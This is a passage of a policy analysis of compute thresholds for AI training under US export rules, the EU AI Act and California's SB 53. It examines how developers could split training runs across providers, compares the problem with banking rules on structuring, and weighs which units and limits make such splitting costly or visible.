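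The agency requires a licence for moving or transferring chips instead of regulating the remote-access service directly. It treats the remote customer as part of the chips' end use, which export controls have long considered, and calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". That description is convincing when a seller ships chips to a data center that it knows will serve a Chinese company, because the agency can attach conditions to the physical export.

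The argument is weaker when a data center already has its chips and later accepts a Chinese customer. Nothing crosses a border or changes hands, and the operator may be a foreign company that had no part in the original export. The agency has to call the new use a transfer within the country, although only the service has changed. Without this step, operators could buy chips for one group of customers and then rent them to another. A successful challenge on this point would leave the checks at the time of sale in place but remove most of the control over how the chips are used afterwards.

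The retroactive reading of the 2023 control faces a similar difficulty, because companies can cite the agency's advice that its regulations did not cover computing services. WilmerHale also sees signs of disagreement within the government. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its publication, even though the Bureau of Industry and Security must apply it.

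Congress could settle much of this by passing the Remote Access Security Act. WilmerHale described the act as a proposal in November 2026, and it will expire if it has not become law by the time the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, so companies can still ask the agency what counts as a link between data centers and whose computing they should add together.

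## Laws that count compute by model

The US remote-access rule leaves data center operators to work out which sites are linked and whose use to add together. The European Union and California avoid these questions by counting compute for each model and making the developer responsible for the total, so the number of clouds, regions or owned chips used makes no difference. But the developer supplies the figure, and neither law requires a cloud provider to confirm it.

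### What the developer has to add up

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it against cyberattacks. (The Act's word for the developer is "provider", which has nothing to do with cloud providers.)

The general rule in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) is to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

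California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the total includes operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification.

Suppose the developer of the 10^26 run also does the other work in this table:

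| Work | Operations | Counts in the EU | Counts in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 2 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private training data with an AI model | 10^25 | Yes | Unclear |
| Testing the model | 5 × 10^24 | No | Probably not |
| Research and failed experiments | 8 × 10^25 | No | Probably not |
| Total | 2.15 × 10^26 | 1.3 × 10^26 | 1.2 to 1.3 × 10^26 |

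If the developer rented all its computing, its cloud providers would together record 2.15 × 10^26 operations, about 65% more than the EU total. The developer must count the compute used to generate data, including data it discards, so if it generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must include the compute for all 100.

Developers may calculate the total from parameters and tokens or from hardware use, and the law allows an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. A developer that estimated 9.3 × 10^24 in good faith could therefore have used 1.2 × 10^25 without notifying anyone. The margin does not affect the example run, which is ten times the threshold.

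For hardware use, the formula is again chips × time × peak speed × utilisation. If the developer mixes chip types, it averages their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changes, it calculates each period separately and adds the results. Suppose it rents 17,600 H100s from five clouds and runs 37,100 of its own A100s for 100 days. The average peak is about 530 trillion operations per second, and at 40% utilisation the total is

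54,700 chips × 8.64 million seconds × 530 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 10^26.

This is the same as for 29,000 H100s at one provider. But averaging utilisation by number of chips can give the wrong total when utilisation differs between chip types. If the A100s achieved only 20%, the true total would be 8 × 10^25, but the averaging would give 6.6 × 10^25. Calculating compute separately for each chip type avoids the error.

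### The example run under both laws

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 operations. Because developers have to reserve chips in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run starts. A developer planning the 10^26 run would therefore have to notify even if it had booked only the first of five clouds. If it could wait until the model passed the threshold, its deadline would be two weeks after about day 10 of the 100-day run.

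With one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens, the run takes about 1.02 × 10^26 operations, barely above California's threshold. Fine-tuning counts toward the total, bringing it to 1.2 × 10^26, even if it takes place months later on another cloud.

A developer also gains little by splitting into subsidiaries. SB 53 places additional duties on large developers, which, according to PolicyRisk's *SB 53*, are those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates.

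Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that training compute is the best available first filter for risky models because it is quantifiable, measurable early and open to outside verification. Counting compute by model has a further advantage when training is split, because the developer already knows where it trained and nobody has to match customers across clouds or establish intent.

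### Models that several companies train

The EU rules also cover groups of companies, which a cloud provider might treat as unrelated customers. If a consortium releases a model its members trained together, the coordinator is usually responsible for it. Training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, which is far below the systemic-risk threshold but above the 10^23 at which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose. If the model is on the EU market, its coordinator would probably have to meet the basic duties for such models.

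The counted total can still be too low when one company continues training another company's model. The Commission generally holds the second company responsible for the modified model only if it adds more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and an independent company adds 2.9 × 10^24, or 32%. The resulting model took 1.19 × 10^25 operations, but read literally, the guidelines make neither company responsible for a model above the threshold. If the second company had added 4 × 10^24, it would have been responsible for the modified model and had to count all 1.3 × 10^25. If the second company works on behalf of the first, the first must count all the operations.

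Distillation, in which a developer uses a large "teacher" model to train a smaller "student", leaves a larger gap. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the teacher, though they count the compute it uses to generate private data for the student. Harned had already described, in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, how a company could keep a teacher trained with more than 10^25 operations off the EU market and release a student trained with fewer. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, estimate that reusing a model in such ways can cut training compute by a factor of up to about ten. At that rate, a student trained with 9 × 10^24 operations could match an ordinary model trained with 9 × 10^25.

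A cloud provider that counts by customer would include the teacher model's compute as well as the student's. Counting by customer is therefore better for detecting work divided among several models, though counting by model is better for detecting a single run split across suppliers.

The Commission can partly remedy this by classifying a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, whatever its training compute. A model that performed as well as the best in the world, but whose developer declared 9 × 10^24 training operations, would be a likely candidate for such a review.

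### What regulators can ask for

*Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2025 study by Erben, Negele and colleagues for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, says a developer might break the rules by reporting too little compute or by not declaring a model at all. The Commission has more information in the first case, because the developer has at least reported a figure.

The Act also requires developers to document their training, including the number of operations, the training time and the known or estimated energy consumption (Annex XI, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy). These figures should be consistent with each other. At 700 watts each, 29,000 H100s use about 49 gigawatt-hours in 100 days, not counting servers and cooling. A declared 9 × 10^24 operations should take only about 4.4 gigawatt-hours on the same chips, so a developer that recorded 49 would need to explain the difference.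 This check catches mistakes and careless lies, but not a developer that lowers both numbers.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes three escalating powers, starting with requests for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, these requests can cover the developer's documentation and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess compliance. That seems broad enough to include cloud invoices and the logs of owned machines. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

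If the answers are insufficient, the European Commission's *Article 92* lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Office demand access to the model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. The weights show how many parameters the model has but not how many tokens it was trained on. Access to the hosting site may not help either, since the developer may have trained the model elsewhere.

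The Commission has five years to impose a fine, and each investigative step restarts the period, normally up to a limit of ten years. Cloud records would have to be kept that long to be useful as evidence.

California's regulators have much less information. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection, but no duty to file a compute total or have it audited. The state's Attorney General enforces the civil penalties (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and the maximum of $1 million is less than half a percent of what the example run costs to rent. State audit duties would help regulators check compute totals only if the auditor could inspect invoices and machine logs. An auditor who reviewed only safety procedures could accept the developer's total without checking it.

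None of these provisions requires a cloud provider to confirm the developer's figure. The EU powers in Articles 91 and 92 apply to the company responsible for the model. The Commission can therefore use them to question Amazon about a model Amazon releases, but not to demand Anthropic's chip-hours from Amazon. It would have to ask Anthropic for Amazon's invoices.

### Cloud records as a check

Erben and colleagues mention cloud providers as possible verifiers. With their chip-hours, a regulator could test the declared total:

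implied utilisation = declared operations ÷ (chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × peak speed).

The example run takes about 70 million H100 chip-hours, so a declared total of 10^26 operations implies 40% utilisation. A declared total of 9 × 10^24 would imply 3.6%, a third of the already low 11% reported for SpaceXAI's own models on Colossus 1.

The regulator may not need records from every cloud to show that the developer declared too little compute. Suppose the developer splits the run equally among five clouds. The table shows how many clouds' records the regulator would need for the recorded operations to exceed the declared total. The table leaves out experiments and other work.

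| Declared total | Whole run on rented chips | 40% of the run on owned chips |
|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10^24 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 3 | 5 |
| 9 × 10^25 | 5 | All 5 are not enough |

A developer's claim to be below the EU threshold of 10^25 operations is easier to contradict than a claim to be below California's, because each of the five clouds has recorded more than 10^25 operations on its own.

But an honest developer's cloud records also exceed its declared total, by a factor of two to four on Egan and Heim's estimate. Suppose the developer used another 10^26 operations for experiments, bringing the total recorded by the five clouds to 2 × 10^26. That is 22 times a declared total of 9 × 10^24, which research can hardly explain, but only four times a declared total of 5 × 10^25, which is within the normal range. Serving models to users would raise the recorded total further. In such cases the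 regulator would need the dates and sizes of individual jobs, since a job that ran on 29,000 chips for 20 days does not look like a small experiment.

The developer could make this comparison much easier by declaring its chip-hours at each supplier. Under the current guidelines, it is asked only for the total, to two significant figures, and the method of estimation. Erben and colleagues recommend that notifications also describe the clusters used in each phase of training, and possibly the network between them if the sites are far apart. With a list by supplier, the Commission could ask the developer to have each cloud provider confirm its own figure. Amazon would confirm 14 million chip-hours without learning what Google had sold. The providers wouldn't have to exchange data with competitors or guess which accounts belong together. Comparing chip-hours would also avoid disputes about utilisation.

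Such confirmation would make it risky to misreport a number, but a developer could still leave out a supplier. If it listed only three of its five clouds, all three lines would be correct and the reported total would be 6 × 10^25. To find the other two, the regulator would have to ask clouds that are not on the list, and these laws would not require them to answer.

For an undeclared model, the regulator would have no list at all, so it would have to start with the cloud providers and look for customers that had used more than 10^25 operations without notifying a model. On H100s at 40% utilisation, that is 7 million chip-hours, or about $21 million at the price assumed earlier. Many companies spend that much on serving or research. The regulator also wouldn't know how many models to expect, because Erben and colleagues' forecasts of the number of models above the threshold, for dates up to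 August 2026, range from 25 to 2,007.

No supplier can confirm how much of the run was done on the owned chips. If the developer does 40% of the run on 11,700 registered H100s, the five clouds can confirm 6 × 10^25 operations, but the register shows only that the owned chips could have added between zero and 10^26 in 100 days. If the clouds' records cover only this run, the total is between 6 × 10^25 and 1.6 × 10^26. A regulator could be sure that the model is above the EU threshold, but would have to rely on the developer's own account of whether it is above California's.

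## How banking rules treat split transactions

Bank regulators have long dealt with customers who divide their cash among several banks so that no single bank reports the full amount. The term "structuring" comes from this field. In 1986 the US Congress made it a crime to split cash transactions to avoid a report. Heim and colleagues cite international anti-money-laundering standards, which require banks to keep records and verify identities, as a precedent for giving cloud providers similar duties.

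### Cash reports and same-day totals

Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Filing obligations for reports of transactions in currency*, a US bank must report every cash deposit, withdrawal or other cash payment of more than $10,000. The bank sends the report to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), an office of the Treasury Department. It must also record how it verified the customer's identity, such as by noting a driving licence number. Writing "known customer" is not enough, according to FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, a manual for bank examiners.

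A bank may also have to report several smaller cash transactions. eCFR's *Aggregation*, a federal regulation, requires a bank to treat transactions across all its domestic branches as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and that they total more than $10,000 in one business day. Cash paid in and cash taken out are totaled separately, and weekend deposits count toward the next business day.

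A bank's duty to add transactions together depends on what it knows. FinCEN ruled on a case in which one person owned three incorporated businesses with separate tax numbers and accounts, and regularly used one business's money to pay the others' expenses. Such payments suggest that the businesses are not independent. A cloud provider could similarly check whether one company pays another's invoices.

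The table applies these rules to a customer with $50,000 in cash. A deposit of exactly $10,000 needs no report, because the duty begins above that amount.

| How the customer deposits $50,000 | Automatic report | Counterpart in compute |
|---|---|---|
| All at once | Yes | The whole run at one provider |
| $10,000 at each of five branches of one bank, same day | Yes, if the bank knows they are for one person | Five regions of one provider |
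| $10,000 at one bank on each of five business days | No | One provider, a fifth at a time |
| $10,000 at each of five banks, same day | No | Five providers in parallel |

A daily total would not work for training compute, as the third row shows. The 100-day example run performs only about 10^24 operations a day, so a daily limit would have to be a hundredth of the 10^26 threshold to catch it. The customer could still get under that limit by training more slowly. The running totals that Egan and Heim propose for cloud providers avoid this problem.

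### The offence of structuring

Congress dealt with the cases in the last two rows by making the splitting a crime. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* forbids anyone to structure a transaction "with one or more domestic financial institutions" for the purpose of evading the reporting duty. Attempting this or helping someone else do it is also an offence. A customer who uses five banks to avoid a report therefore breaks the law even though none of the banks has to file one.

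The offence depends on the customer's purpose. A shopkeeper who divides deposits to avoid a report commits it even if the money was earned honestly, but depositing $9,000 every day is not an offence if that is what the shop takes. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the person breaks another US law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

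The same provision forbids causing a bank to omit a report or to file one with a material omission or misstatement. A similar ban for compute could apply to a customer who told a cloud provider that the half of a training run it hosted was the whole project. A prosecutor would have to prove that the customer meant to avoid a report, but not that the model was dangerous.

None of the compute laws described so far appears to make structuring a separate offence. There is less need for one under the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, because the developer's duties cover the whole model however it splits the training. The gap matters more under the US remote-access rule, which does not make it an offence for a Chinese company to use two unconnected foreign operators to stay below the licensing threshold.

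US export regulations contain a general ban on acting with intent to evade them, and a prosecutor might try to use it against such a company. That case would be harder to make than a banking case, because the company could argue that neither operator needed a licence, so there was nothing to evade. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would ban breaking up clusters, which is closer to the banking offence, but the treaty is only a proposal.

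Intent would also be harder to prove with split training than with split deposits. Someone who deposits just under $10,000 in cash at each of five banks in one afternoon has few innocent explanations, but a developer could have contracts with five cloud providers for many innocent reasons, including price and a shortage of chips.

### Finding deposits at different banks

Making it an offence to split deposits to avoid reporting deters some customers, but it does not help anyone find the five deposits. Each bank sees one lawful deposit, and the aggregation rule does not require it to ask about the other four.

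Banks must also report activity they find suspicious. The threshold is usually $5,000 or $25,000, depending on the suspected violation and whether the bank can identify a suspect, according to PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*. A $10,000 deposit can therefore lead to a suspicious-activity report even though it is too small to require an automatic report. If several banks report the same person, FinCEN can connect the deposits. But a single $10,000 deposit may not look suspicious to a bank that doesn't know about the others.

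Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that his department was working on higher thresholds that would take into account how long a bank has known a customer. Such leeway would work poorly for compute, because the customers that cloud providers know best include the developers of the largest models.

FinCEN can also temporarily lower the cash reporting threshold where it expects evasion. National Law Review's *FinCEN Reissues Geographic Targeting Order for Money Services Businesses* describes an order for parts of Texas and New Mexico that runs from September 2026 to March 2027. Currency exchangers, cheque cashers and similar businesses there must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. To avoid a report, a customer with $50,000 would need at least 51 transactions instead of five. FinCEN encourages the businesses to report customers who seem to be splitting transactions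 to stay below the threshold. A regulator with the same power over cloud providers could lower a reporting threshold for a few months when it suspected that a training run was being split, without permanently burdening ordinary customers.

Banks may also share information with each other about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, and Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects eligible institutions from liability when they do. FinCEN updated its guidance in June 2026 to clarify that banks may share in real time, according to Orrick's *FinCEN issues updated guidance for financial institutions* (2026). A bank can send information to another bank even if it has no reason to think they share a customer, according to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)*. This is useful against split deposits because the first bank usually doesn't know which other banks the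 customer has visited.

The weakness of information sharing under Section 314(b) is that it is optional. Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Expands Section 314(b) Information-Sharing Guidance to Incorporate Fraud* notes that FinCEN strongly encourages banks to register. But Berkovic's *FinCEN 314(b) Information Sharing*, a post on a software vendor's blog, puts participation at roughly 6,100 of the more than 324,000 institutions that file reports, or about 2%. The share of customers covered could be much higher if most large banks take part.

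### Tests with pooled bank records

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, has tested how much more money laundering banks could detect by pooling their records. For *Project Aurora* (2023), researchers generated two months of artificial payments among 155,250 people and companies with accounts at 29 institutions in six countries. They added laundering schemes, including "smurfing", in which launderers break money into small amounts to stay below reporting thresholds. They then tried to find the launderers using each institution's own records, records pooled within each country, and records pooled across all six countries.

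BIS reports that machine learning on pooled cross-border records found three times as many launderers as current methods, with 80% fewer false alarms. This comparison exaggerates the benefit of pooling because it changed both the software and the data. The current methods were fixed rules that each bank applied alone, and they found at most 25% of the launderers. Machine learning found more than twice as many even when each bank worked alone, and about 75% of launderers with cross-border records that the researchers had encrypted or blurred for privacy.

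The reduction in false alarms can be divided in the same way. For every 1,000 false alarms raised by the fixed rules, machine learning at individual banks would raise about 600, and machine learning on national records about 250. Pooling would account for about 350 of the 750 fewer false alarms, or a little under half.

Another version of the test kept all payment records at the banks, which shared only what their models had learned. This approach reduced false alarms by 40%, no more than machine learning had achieved at individual banks. Cloud providers that exchanged tips on recognising suspicious customers, but not the amounts and dates of their purchases, might also do no better than they would alone.

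The researchers had hoped to fully encrypt all the records, but the encrypted data was too large to process. Cloud providers would have less trouble, since a list of each large customer's monthly chip-hours is tiny compared with a country's payment records.

The artificial data were also tidier than real records. Every institution used the same format, nothing was missing, and no laundering scheme lasted longer than 14 days. BIS considers real-world trials essential. The project's second phase began in July 2025 with a call for case studies, according to BIS's web page *Project Aurora*.

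*Project Hertha*, a later test by BIS and the Bank of England, found a smaller gain. It simulated a year of British payments, with 1.8 million accounts at eight artificial banks and 2,000 laundering schemes. The banks knew their own customers well. The operator of the payment system could see transfers between all the banks, but only the time, amount and purpose of each transfer, plus a code for the sender and one for the receiver.

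Every method had to flag the same number of accounts, 1% of the total, which makes this a fairer comparison than Aurora's. The banks alone found 44% of the illicit accounts, and the operator alone found 39%. When the banks added the operator's risk scores to their own data, they found 49%. In a group of 100,000 accounts with 1,000 illicit ones, correct flags would rise from 440 to 490 and false alarms would fall from 560 to 510. BIS calls the improvement "material, but small".

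The operator's view helped most with schemes that used many accounts at different banks, and with patterns that were new to the software. For the new patterns, detection rose from 33% to 41%. The operator did much worse on schemes that used few accounts and mixed bank transfers with cash, which it could not see. A regulator that pooled cloud records would have the same trouble with a developer that did part of the training on its own chips.

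Both projects relied on examples of known laundering to train their best models. When the Hertha researchers withheld the examples, the operator's detection rate dropped from 39% to 6%, and more than nine in ten flags were wrong. A compute regulator would have no confirmed cases of structuring to learn from. It could add up five totals under one customer's name without such cases, but it might need them to recognise a customer that used a different shell company at each provider.

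### Differences between cash and compute

There are far fewer compute providers than banks, so a government could require every provider to report instead of relying on volunteers. A law like section 314(b) would also give providers that share customer data firmer protection than the guidance on competition law that Egan and Heim ask for.

The purchases are also much larger. A fifth of the example run costs about $42 million at the price assumed earlier, and a provider is likely to learn more about a customer spending that much than a bank clerk learns about someone depositing $10,000. The provider can also watch the work for weeks, while the clerk handles the deposit in minutes.

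Cloud providers have no common identifier for the companies they serve, so matching a customer's accounts across providers is harder than it is for banks, which can use tax numbers.

Cloud providers also have no counterpart to FinCEN's central collection of reports. Creating one would achieve little if providers reported only customers above the legal threshold, because none of the shares in the five-way split would appear in it. Banks partly avoid this problem because they can report suspicions about smaller amounts. For compute, the simplest solution would be to set the reporting threshold for providers below the threshold for the developer's own duties. If providers reported at 10^24 operations, the cutoff that Seferis and Fist use for individual jobs, the database would include all five shares. It would also include the records of many ordinary companies, since 10^24 operations cost only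 about $2 million.

More reporting duties can also produce worse reports. According to BIS, banks that fear penalties report too much and drop customers who seem risky. Cloud providers might likewise turn away small or foreign developers whose owners are hard to check.

Hardware that a developer owns is the hardest part to fit into the comparison. It is like cash that never enters a bank, because no outside company records its use. US law covers some of that cash by requiring shops and other non-financial businesses to report large cash payments, and since 2001 the structuring offence has also covered people who split payments to avoid these reports. The equivalent for compute would be to require chip sellers to report large purchases and to ban dividing orders to avoid a report.

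## Which units of volume make splitting costly or visible

Under the US cash-reporting rule, banks total a customer's cash deposits separately for each business day. A limit on compute also needs a unit and a period, and these determine how a customer can get around it. If the limit applies to the capacity a customer holds at one time, the customer can avoid it by training more slowly. If it applies to the operations accumulated at each provider, training more slowly doesn't help, but the customer can split the work among more providers.

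### Waiting or adding operators

The 757 H100s that fit under the US remote-access rule's limit of 12 million TPP perform about 9.45 × 10^24 operations in a year at 40% utilisation. They would pass the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 after 386 days, but the 10^26 run would take them about 10.6 years. A customer who wants to finish that run sooner has to use several operators at the same time.

The table shows how many it needs. For comparison, the table also includes a limit of 10^25 accumulated operations at each provider, the same number as the EU threshold for models, from which it is taken. No law imposes such a limit on providers.

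| Length of the 10^26 run | Operators needed at 12 million TPP each | Providers needed below 10^25 operations each | Needed if both limits apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 days | 39 | 11 | 39 |
| 1 year | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| 18 months | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 years | 4 | 11 | 11 |
| 11 years | 1 | 11 | 11 |

These numbers are based on the assumptions that splitting causes no loss of efficiency and that training one model at several operators' sites does not by itself link those sites under the US rule.

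The capacity limit is harder to meet for a developer in a hurry, and the total limit is harder for one with time to spare. The number of providers needed under either limit can change. 8-bit training can double an H100's speed without raising its TPP, so under the capacity limit 20 operators would be enough for a 100-day run and six for a year-long run. Under the total limit, the number depends only on where the regulator sets the limit. At 10^24 operations per provider, the customer would need 101 providers.

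### Rolling windows

A total that never resets reaches the limit for every customer who stays long enough. A rolling window avoids this by counting only the most recent months. But if the window is shorter than the training run, the early part of the run drops out of the count before the model is finished.

| Window for a limit of 10^25 operations | Steady use that reaches the limit | Providers needed for a three-year run of 10^26 |
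|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 800 H100s | 4 |
| 18 months | 530 H100s | 6 |
| 3 years | 270 H100s | 11 |

A longer window is therefore harder to get around by training slowly, but it also covers smaller customers. Eighteen months, the longest run that Seferis and Fist expect a developer to accept, looks like a reasonable compromise. A developer who spread the run over exactly 18 months would still need 11 providers.

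Limits set per calendar year work worse than limits over a rolling window. The withdrawn US allowance of 26.9 million TPP applied to each calendar year, however many shipments a buyer ordered, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Splitting an order into small shipments therefore gained the buyer nothing, but ordering the full amount in December and again in January would have brought in about 3,400 H100s within weeks. A limit of 10^25 operations per calendar year would have the same weakness. A 100-day run that started in mid-November could use each provider's allowance twice, so it would need six providers instead of 11.

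### Counting by ultimate parent

If operators counted each account or subsidiary separately, one operator could host all 39 shares of the 100-day run for 39 subsidiaries of the same company. Counting by ultimate parent prevents this, so the customer would have to find 39 unlinked operators. The US rule counts by ultimate parent but does not combine records across operators. If a regulator combined them, it would find about 463 million TPP for the parent, more than 38 times the threshold, and using more operators would not reduce that total.

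The count also has to include computing that the customer obtains through intermediaries. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that these channels have been poorly controlled. Megaspeed, which has reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips, is under criminal investigation in the United States, and ChinaTalk treats the case as evidence that capacity reaches Chinese firms through seemingly harmless intermediaries.

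ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese developers rent the equivalent of 1.2 million H100s in clusters large enough for frontier training. To stay below the threshold, they would have to split that capacity into nearly 1,600 shares of 757 chips. A customer of that size would find it much easier to hide its identity at a few large sites than to split its capacity this way. For the biggest customers, the ownership check therefore probably matters more than the exact TPP threshold.

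### The other units

Counting operations directly would avoid the differences between chips, but the total a developer declares can differ from the total the chips perform. To save memory, chips often repeat calculations during training instead of storing the results. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a run declared at 10^25 operations for which the chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. A rule therefore has to specify whether repeated calculations count.

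Chip-hours are easier to establish. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that even sensors outside a chip offer no simple way to measure how fast it is computing, and lists counting active chip-hours as one alternative. Without a conversion for chip type, however, a limit on chip-hours would allow more computation with each new generation of chips. At 40% utilisation, seven million chip-hours yield about 10^25 operations on H100s and about 2.3 × 10^25 on Nvidia's B200.

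Spending has an advantage over the technical units because investors and auditors can see some of it. But prices vary, so $21 million buys roughly 10^25 operations at $3 per chip-hour and roughly 1.5 × 10^25 at $2. Dollar figures also don't show how the customer used the computing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) makes this point about public estimates, which cannot separate training from experiments or from serving models, although developers probably track these uses closely themselves.

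A limit on accelerator memory works well for very small clusters, where Rahman estimates it forces a developer to use about five times as many sites. It would add nothing at the scale of the US rule. An operator with 757 H100s has about 60,600 GB of accelerator memory, enough for the weights and optimiser data of a model with five trillion parameters. The example model has one trillion parameters and needs 12,000 GB, which 150 H100s can hold.

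Data sent between providers shows that jobs are connected but doesn't measure their size, so it is most useful for deciding which capacities belong together. Each provider can measure traffic at its own end, but adding the sender's and receiver's records would count each transfer twice. A customer can reduce the traffic, but the model will be somewhat worse. Training at one provider after another produces little traffic.

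Facility power is the only unit here that an outsider can measure at an owned site without access to the chips. Power reflects computing capacity, while energy reflects total compute over time, so a site can stay below a power limit by training slowly. Ansari found in April 2026 that no published study had measured how often power-based detection raised false alarms. Kimpson and colleagues began to fill that gap with simulations published in October, but a regulator would still have to set the alarm level from its own recordings, using either periods known to be free of training or artificial traces based on the observed ones.

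Power readings are more useful alongside a list of chips. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA. A site that declared 757 H100s but drew 10 megawatts would be using about ten times the power those chips need, and its operator would have to explain the excess to the authorities.

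Counting chips on site can also give a false total. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes an indictment of three men connected to the server maker Super Micro. The alleged scheme used non-working replicas with serial-number stickers to stand in for servers that had already gone to China. Inspectors therefore need to check that the machines run.

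| Unit | Who can measure it | Does it add up across providers? | What the customer gives up to stay below a limit | Splitting it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total operations | Developer; provider, by estimate | Yes, if records identify the customer | Convenience: it needs more providers | Shares at providers that don't pool records; owned chips |
| Chip-hours | Provider, from invoices | Yes, after conversion by chip type | Little, if it can switch to faster chips | The same |
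| Spending | Provider, auditors, some investors | Yes, but prices differ | Little, if it can negotiate a lower price | The same, plus cheap or prepaid capacity |
| Capacity at one time | Provider; inspectors | Only for periods that overlap | Time | Slow training; parallel shares at separate providers |
| Aggregate TPP across linked sites | Operator; chip seller, in part | Only within the linked group | Time, or the benefits of linked sites | Parallel shares at unlinked operators |
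| Accelerator memory | Owner; inspectors; chip registry | Yes | Large models at small sites | Many small sites with smaller models |
| Data sent between providers | Each provider, at its own end | No, both ends record the same transfer | Some model quality | Training in sequence |
| Facility power | Site operator, electricity company | By site, but not by customer | Time, large sites or older chips | Customers who share a building; small sites |

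WilmerHale describes aggregate TPP as the combined TPP of the advanced chips and listed equipment in a group, so it may also exclude chips too slow to be on the control list.

### What splitting costs

A customer can cheaply stay under a limit on accumulated operations by training with one provider after another. Using 11 providers requires ten handovers, which cost about $2.3 million in total at the prices assumed earlier, or 1.1% of the rent. The difficulty is finding 11 providers that can each supply 29,000 H100s for nine days.

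A sequential split does nothing to meet the capacity limit, since each provider would supply 39 times the permitted amount. The customer has to train in parallel, and the model may suffer. Epoch AI's older figure, a 50% increase in compute for eight sites, can be extended to other numbers of sites:

compute needed = 10^26 × (number of sites)^0.195.

For 39 sites, this doubles the compute. Since every operator is already at its limit, the customer must add operators to make up the loss, and each added operator causes some further loss. The calculation settles at 94 operators for a 100-day run and 19 for a year-long run. The rental cost rises from $210 million to about $510 million for the 100-day run and $370 million for the year-long run.

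Rahman's simulation gives a similar result using a different method. A developer using 34 small sites to reach 10^25 operations gets only 37% of the value of the operations performed, and training over ordinary 100-megabit connections costs about three times as much as training in one place. Most of the loss comes from averaging copies of the model that were trained on different data.

Both estimates are probably too high for the example run, because the loss seems to shrink as models grow and Rahman's 34-site case uses a model with only 160 billion parameters. The number of operators for a 100-day run is likely between 39 and 94.

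The alternative is to wait, but a run that takes a year finishes 265 days later than one that takes 100 days. At the threefold yearly gain in training efficiency mentioned earlier, a competitor could by then match the model with about 4.5 × 10^25 operations, for about $95 million. The slow developer pays the same rent as before, but its model has lost more than half of its lead in compute.

ChinaTalk estimates that every additional 10 percentage points of China's rented computing that the US rule stops will set back China's frontier compute by a little more than a month by the end of 2028. Its model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, on the assumption that frontier training requires them. If developers learn to train leading models across operators with 757 chips each, the delay will be shorter than estimated. ChinaTalk also warns that the model measures computing, not the quality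 of the resulting AI, where the gap is likely narrower.

The commercial costs are harder to establish because none of the studies and contracts described so far gives a price for lost volume discounts or for the staff who would manage dozens of suppliers. Rough assumptions can indicate their size. Each of the 39 shares of the 100-day run would be a contract worth about $5.5 million. If such small orders raised the price by 10%, the customer would pay another $21 million in total. One full-time employee per operator, at $300,000 a year, would add $12 million even if all of them stayed a full year. Transfer fees would come to about $14 million if the sites exchanged full updates every 500 steps in a run of a million steps.

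Together these items come to $47 million, or 22% of the rent. A company determined to train in secret could afford that. Lower model quality and lost time are larger setbacks, and both result from the capacity limit. The extra suppliers matter more for visibility, because employees at 39 companies would know about the customer.

### Using both limits

When both limits apply, the most that one provider can contribute without attracting attention is

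the smaller of (permitted rate × length of the run) and permitted total.

The customer can no longer solve its problem by waiting, because the total keeps growing, or by quick handovers between large providers, because each would exceed the capacity limit. It needs at least 11 providers however long it waits, and 39 if it wants the model in 100 days.

This holds only if exceeding either limit alone triggers a check. If the rule requires exceeding both, a customer can avoid the check by staying below whichever limit is easier. The 2023 executive order's provisional test for foreign customers had this flaw.

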